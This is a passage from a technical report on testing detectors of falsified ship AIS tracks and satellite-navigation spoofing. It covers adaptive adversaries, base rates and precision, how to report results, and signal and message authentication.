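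Radio conditions can have a similar effect. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) reports that detectors of counterfeit satellite signals were nearly perfect in conditions like those in their training data, but much worse outdoors or when the direct path to the transmitter was blocked. The researchers used the same transmitter and receiver throughout, so new equipment did not cause the drop.

The Istanbul detector, which was not retrained between tests, gives the clearest AIS example of how a change in tactics can defeat a detector. When the adversary changed from an unfamiliar ship to a known ship using another's identity, the AUROC for checking whether the transmitter was known fell from 0.956 to 0.500, which is no better than chance. Checking whether the transmitter belonged to the ship it claimed to be gave an AUROC of 0.991 against the same adversary. The signals were good enough to detect the false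 identity, but the first check missed it because the transmitter was a known one.

For position falsification, a tester could train a detector on circles and frozen positions, score it on simulated port calls, and then repeat this with each tactic left out of training in turn. Models of normal traffic never train on false tracks, but they need the same test because their developers choose thresholds and inputs with known cases in mind.

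That last problem is hard to avoid with old data. A developer who has read about Khor al Zubair still knows about it, even if the training records stop in 2024. The cleaner test is to freeze the detector and its threshold, store a dated copy, and score it on cases that investigators uncover later. This takes months or years and may produce only a few confirmed cases.

### How operators respond to the detector

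Testing a frozen detector on later traffic may still not show how well it works against adversaries who adapt to it. Economists and computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people who know that a rule will judge them change the behavior it measures if doing so benefits them overall.

Suppose past records contain 100 tankers that hid a cargo, and a new rule would have caught 90 of them. Passing the check is worth $500,000 to each operator. If changing the feature the rule uses costs an operator $20,000, all 90 have reason to do it, and the rule may soon catch none. If the change requires a $1 million detour, none of them does, and the rule keeps catching 90. The past records are the same in both cases, so no way of splitting them for testing can show which will happen.

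Researchers can estimate the cost of evading a detector from evidence such as freight rates, equipment prices and terminal locations. Changing broadcast data usually costs much less than loading a tanker somewhere else. A detector that compares the broadcast with evidence of loading should therefore be harder to evade than one that looks for unusual track shapes. Operators can adapt only if they learn about the detection rule, and some won't bother if their buyers never check.

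Operators' past reactions give some guidance on how they might respond to a new detector. The usual account is that they moved from switching off AIS to broadcasting false positions in response to earlier pressure, though the evidence for this is patchy. The changes of flag in 2026, also a response to earlier pressure, suggest that operators can adapt within months. But a new detector may make a different change worthwhile.

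Falling accuracy is also a poor measure of adversaries' response, because a detector can get worse when honest behaviour changes, as it did in the Gulf in March 2026. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) plausibly assumes in one of its tests that accuracy falls because adversaries alter malware to avoid detection. Kamol and colleagues, however, found that the features of genuine apps changed more than those of malware.

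Using a detector also changes the labels. Investigators tend to examine the ships it flags, so confirmed cases accumulate among the kinds of spoofing it already catches, while the spoofed tracks it misses stay in the "normal" data. A later test on those labels would overstate the detector's performance. Random satellite checks on the "normal" tracks would reduce this bias but would require examining many innocent ships.

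A detector's operator could measure part of how adversaries respond by running the detector silently for several months, then acting on its alarms, and comparing the two periods. If detected cases fell after the change, ship operators might have stopped falsifying their tracks, found another method, or moved to another port. Satellite checks on the same terminals in both periods would help tell these explanations apart. The Black Sea tankers offer a rough version of this test, because the press described their frozen coordinates in October 2026. If the pattern has since disappeared, publicity may be the reason, but so may a change in the threat from drones.

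## Combining the tests and stating what a detector can do

A detector put through all three kinds of test gets several scores, and they often disagree. The Istanbul detector did well on transmitters new to it but no better than chance on known ships using another ship's number. An average of the two results would not describe the detector, so a tester has to keep them separate and know which claim each one supports.

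### What each test can and cannot show

| | Fixed labelled data | Injected tracks or signals | Later dates, other seas, new tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reveal | Which detector or version does better on the same cases | A particular false track that the detector misses | Whether the score and the alarm threshold still hold |
| Cannot reveal | How the detector handles falsification missing from the set | How often real operators would use that track | How operators will respond once the detector is in use |
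| Cost | Little computing time, but expensive labels | Expert time for each detector, and permits for outdoor signals | Months of waiting, and new labels |
| Characteristic error | The labels follow from the detector's own input | The tester picks cases that the detector can catch | The detector passes one kind of change and the tester assumes it would pass the others |
| Documented case | Rostock: the label counted empty time slots that the network received as input | Submarine cables: researchers altered tracks by about 170 metres, a size they chose to be detectable | Istanbul: ten days barely changed the AUROC, but a different kind of impostor cut it to chance |

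All three errors make a detector look better than it is. A score can also be too low, usually because the test cases don't match the job the detector was built for.

### A detector that flags only ships going wrong together

Raymaker and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and the SeaSpoofFinder team all look for several ships whose records go wrong at about the same time and place. The table shows how a detector built on that rule would perform in each test. "Published" marks a result one of these teams reported, and "inferred" marks a conclusion from how such detectors work.

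| Target | Fixed data | Injection | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference in busy waters | Published: 13 zones with outside support, and an unknown number missed | Inferred: high, if the tester displaces neighbouring ships together | Published: the same two zones appear in US and Danish public feeds |
| One tanker's false voyage | Published: the method sets single-ship cases aside | Inferred: 0% | Inferred: 0% in any sea or year |
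| Interference in thin traffic | Published: the smallest zones vanish first when settings change | Inferred: falls towards 0% as the tester removes ships | Inferred: falls whenever ships leave the area |

Nobody has run this detector on the KDD 2026 benchmark, but it would probably score about 0.5 on every kind of anomaly. Hwang and colleagues altered one ship's track at a time, and the position reports in their data are about an hour apart. The Georgia Tech filter restarts after seven minutes without a report, so it would never have a prediction to compare with the next one. A buyer who ranked products by that benchmark would reject a program that picks out the Port Sudan interference in data recorded months before the *MSC Antonia* ran aground.

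The detector is nearly useless for sanctions work. Raymaker and colleagues keep the isolated cases on a list labelled "self-spoofed or faulty". If a ship's name, call sign or flag changes while its MMSI stays the same, they treat the number as one that different ships have reused. They could therefore misclassify a tanker that took a new name to hide its history. The list is a source of leads, but a plausible false voyage would never appear on it, because it breaks no rule about motion.

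A combined score can hide a detector's failure to find one kind of false track. Suppose a tester uses 200 false tracks, of which 190 come from ships whose reported positions interference shifted together and ten come from tankers acting alone. If the detector finds 180 of the first group and none of the tankers, its detection rate is 90%, which would badly mislead a customs officer looking for such tankers.

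Thin traffic can also cause the Georgia Tech method to miss interference, because with only two or three ships in range, the lines it draws usually cross too few times to form a cluster. Raymaker and colleagues varied the number of crossings required from 3 to 10, and all 17 broader regions on their map still appeared at every setting from 3 to 7. But their check counted only how many known regions reappeared, so it can't show what the original settings had missed. Park and colleagues also require that most ships in a group be affected, which protects against chance groupings but would reject real interference that disturbed only some receivers.

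The loss can come at the worst time. When traffic through the Strait of Hormuz all but stopped in March 2026, a detector of this kind would have had few ships to compare in the strait itself. It would probably still have found the interference in the Gulf, where hundreds of ships were waiting.

### How many flagged ships are real

What an alarm is worth to an analyst depends on the detector's precision, and so on how rare false records are. If $\pi$ is the base rate (the share of all ships whose records really are false), $R$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

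$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}$$

Park and colleagues found 134 ships with spoofing-consistent records among 37,460 near Korea, a base rate of 0.36%. The table applies a 90% detection rate to those counts. The table's performance rates are illustrative and don't describe any real detector.

| False-alarm rate | Affected ships flagged | Genuine ships flagged | Share of flagged ships that are true cases |
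|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 121 | 1,866 | 6% |
| 1% | 121 | 373 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 121 | 37 | 76% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag about 33 ships a day over the 60 days of the study, and two of each day's 33 would be true cases. For half of the flagged ships to be true cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

The count of 134 affected ships comes from a method that nobody could check against known events. If only half of those ships were really affected, precision would be 3% at the highest false-alarm rate in the table and 62% at the lowest. If ten times as many ships were affected, it would be 40% and 97%. In both cases, the false-alarm rate matters much more than a few percentage points of detection rate, because so few ships are affected.

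The base rate can also be high. Nearly half of the voyages at Khor al Zubair in early 2025 were probably simulated, so a detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms would have a precision of about 95% there, against 6% off Korea. No current detector is likely to catch 90% of simulated voyages that look normal, but the comparison shows that precision measured in one sea is a poor guide to precision in another. It is also a reason to run a mediocre detector on a few suspect ports before a whole ocean.

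The number of transmissions over which a rate is measured matters as much as the rate itself. Abdul Razak and colleagues measured their 5.3% rate over runs of 50 transmissions. When they ran the detector continuously on genuine ships at least ten days after training, at a threshold close to the refreshed ones, it raised a false alarm about every 433 transmissions on average. A ship under way transmits every 2 to 10 seconds, so if the receiver hears every report, that is one false alarm per ship every 14 to 72 minutes. This would be far too many for a busy strait, unless analysts required repeated alarms before acting.

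The theory behind the detector had predicted an average of more than $10^{14}$ transmissions between false alarms at that threshold. It assumes that genuine signals keep behaving as they did during calibration. They did not, so a false-alarm rate calculated from a formula is a poor substitute for a measured one.

### Reporting a result

A test report should first describe the adversary the tester assumed, including what that adversary knows about the detector. At Istanbul, detection fell from 98% to 58% when the impostor made an informed choice of identity, and each figure is correct for the adversary it was measured against. The report should then give the source of the labels, because a score against satellite images supports a different claim from a score against another program's output.

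Testers should fix the detector's threshold before seeing the test data and report the false-alarm rate at that threshold. Raymaker and colleagues chose their 5 km limit and 70% rule by looking at how one winter's data were distributed, then used the same data to check 22 busy ports. That check flagged about 0.1% of ships, but the figure is not a false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed beforehand. To support a claim of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 genuine ships without a single false alarm.

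Results should be reported separately for each type of falsification, and a range is less misleading than a single number. For example, interference near the Canary Islands affected 7 ships at its peak by a strict count and 403 by a loose one. Both counts are correct under their own definitions, but the range between them is not a confidence interval, and the true number could lie outside it.

The data source can also change the results. For the Gulf of Mexico event of 31 December 2024, the same program counted 13 to 1,196 ships in Spire's worldwide feed and 10 to 634 in the US government's coastal feed. Two vendors testing the same detector on different feeds could therefore publish upper figures that differ nearly twofold.

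Comparisons with rival detectors need a similar note on how the tester set up the rivals. Abdul Razak and colleagues rebuilt a rival network called GLFormer, whose code is not public, and put it inside their own detector. GLFormer had an AUROC of 0.652 with the input its developers had described and 0.849 with the fuller radio signal that Abdul Razak and colleagues' own network uses. They reported both figures, although the first alone would have made their own network's 0.956 look more impressive.

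Finally, a result should come with a date for repeating the test. The right interval depends on what changes. For the Istanbul detector, Abdul Razak and colleagues tracked how unusual genuine transmissions looked compared with the calibration set, on a scale where 1 means no change.

| Time since training | Average for genuine transmissions |
|---|---|
| Same session, random split | 1.00 |
| At least half an hour | 1.48 |
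| About 5 days | 1.53 |
| At least 10 days | 1.61 |

About four-fifths of the rise had already occurred at a gap of half an hour. A fixed retest date would be too late for a detector like that, so its operator would do better to monitor this number continuously and repeat the test when it changes. For false tracks, the triggers for retesting are events such as a new port rule, a wave of reflagging or a newspaper article that describes what the detector looks for. A fixed time limit between tests is still useful as a backstop. Six months seems reasonable for tankers, given that the 2026 flag changes took only months, but that is a judgement.

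Under these rules, a fair statement about the Georgia Tech detector might read:

The detector looks for satellite-navigation interference that moves many ships' reported positions at once, and it assumes that the sender ignores AIS detectors. In Spire's data for winter 2024–25 it found 31 zones, and outside reports support 13 of them. Nobody has measured how much interference it misses. It flagged about 0.1% of ships at 22 busy ports, using settings its developers chose on the same winter's data. It does not detect a ship that falsifies its own record, and it works poorly where there are few ships. These results are almost two years old and predate the 2026 war, so the test is due to be repeated.

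### The order of the tests, and when to stop

Testing should begin with a few injected tracks, written from the description of the adversary, because a failure on them can end the exercise early. One simulated port call would show within hours, before anyone has paid for labels, that the group detector is the wrong tool for sanctions work. The tester should next run the detector on the fixed data set and score a very simple rule beside it to expose circular labels. The tester should then freeze the settings and test the detector on later records and other seas.

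A full adaptive test belongs at the end because it is the most demanding step and has to be redone with a new attack after any repair to the detector. Testing in this order may expose a fatal weakness late, but the few injected cases at the start reduce that risk without eliminating it.

Testing should stop when further results can't change the decision. That may happen early if the detector's design excludes the user's target. It also happens when the detector raises more false alarms than the user can investigate. For example, a team that can investigate ten ships a day gains nothing from an adaptive test of a detector that flags 33 a day, two of them correctly. It makes more sense to cut the false alarms first.

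A tester should also stop scoring when the remaining errors are disputes about labels. If a detector's output differs from the benchmark's labels mainly in places like Amsterdam, where repeated jumps are probably a data fault, more runs will not show which is right. The tester would learn more by investigating what happened there.

Stopping after good results is harder to justify, because an adaptive test that has found no weakness could always continue. A practical solution is for testers to agree on a budget in advance and publish it with the result, the number of attempts and what they knew about the detector. For example, "no successful false track in 40 attempts by two people with full access" is much more informative than "robust".

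### The case for better evidence

Some of the effort that goes into detectors would probably do more good if it went into a second check of the ships they flag. In the Korean example at a 5% false-alarm rate, 6% of the 1,987 flagged ships are true cases. Suppose a second check also catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ships, and its errors are independent of the detector's. About 109 affected ships and 93 genuine ones would remain. Two mediocre checks would together raise precision from 6% to 54%, though the second would miss 12 of the true cases the detector had flagged.

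The hard part of combining tests is making them independent. A second program that reads the same AIS feed will tend to make the same mistakes, and so will a port-call record derived from AIS. Evidence of interference can come from the satellite-navigation signals themselves. ESA supports a Norwegian system, ARFIDAAS, that monitors satellite-navigation frequencies continuously, and an Austrian company, Dimetor, that uses receivers already mounted on mobile-phone towers and could in time map jamming and spoofing across a country. Park and colleagues want to check their method against ground stations and aircraft broadcasts. They also want a standard way for ships to report interference, like the notices that aviation authorities issue to pilots. Any of these could help establish which of their 48 spoofing-consistent events were real, but checking a tanker in mid-ocean would still require a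 satellite image.

Governments may also get a second source of ship positions from Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), a system through which ships report regularly to governments, separately from AIS. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes draft rules that would give coastal states these reports free of charge, with adoption on the agenda for December 2026. The change may not take effect until 2032, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). Comparing the two sources could expose a ship that falsifies only its AIS. But LRIT positions also come from satellite navigation on board, so both sources would show the same wrong position if interference had misled the ship's receivers.

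### Signed signals and signed messages

Unlike detection, authentication makes false data harder to send. It can apply to the satellite signal that a ship receives or to the message that the ship broadcasts.

Satellite navigation is further along. Europe's Galileo system has offered an authentication service, OSNMA, since 24 July 2025. Its satellites add a digital signature to the signal most receivers already use, and receivers check the signature against public keys. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*, the service is free and many receivers need only a software change to use it. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph that supports it. Uptake at sea is much smaller. EUSPA's *EU patrol vessels adopt Galileo OSNMA for secure positioning* describes a pilot with the EU border agency Frontex, after which Romania became one of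 the first countries to require authenticated positions on new patrol vessels.

OSNMA doesn't stop anyone from broadcasting a false signal or protect against jamming, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges. It also authenticates only the data in the signal, while a receiver needs the signals' arrival times as well to work out its position. A separate service to authenticate that part was not yet available in July 2026. Testing began with a few satellites in December 2025, and the Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) gave 2026 as the target for the whole constellation.

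If merchant ships adopt OSNMA, interference should look different in AIS data. A receiver that rejects a false signal may report no position, leaving a gap where a false track would have appeared before. A detector that only examines tracks would then find less interference, even if the interference had not declined. This is an inference, but it is a good reason to repeat any test after ships change their receivers.

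Signed AIS messages are further off. In May 2026 the IMO approved the VHF data exchange system (VDES) as an alternative to AIS. VDES keeps the AIS broadcasts and adds faster channels, which could carry signatures. The rules should take effect on 1 January 2028, but carrying VDES will remain voluntary.

The format of the signatures has also been a problem. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025) notes that no authentication system had been settled for the messages that VDES carries to users. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, three times the length of an AIS position report, and radio capacity is scarce in busy waters. The paper proposes ordinary signatures where traffic is light. Where a shore station controls a crowded channel, it proposes a scheme called TESLA, in which the sender attaches a short code and later releases the key to check it. Its examples are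 mostly messages from shore to ship, such as a warning or the position of a virtual buoy. Wimpenny describes the buoy case for IALA, with the signature on a separate channel, as in the lighthouse authorities' 2024 trial. Authenticating ships' reports of their own positions, which is what tanker trackers need, is a different and larger task.

Even a complete system would not solve the main sanctions problem, because a signature shows only that a message came from the holder of a particular key and was not altered on the way, not that the position is true. The operator of the *Skipper* could have used the ship's own key to sign every false report of a position off Guyana. Signatures would help most against impostors using another ship's MMSI and against invented messages like the false naval tracks of 2020–21. Two ships that agree to swap identities could presumably swap keys as well.

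Flag states would probably issue the keys, which would make the system weakest at the registries that dark-fleet tankers already use. Authorities might one day treat a tanker as suspect because its messages are unsigned, as some now do when a tanker lacks recognised insurance. That would only work once most legitimate ships sign their messages, and nobody can say when that will happen while carrying the equipment is voluntary.
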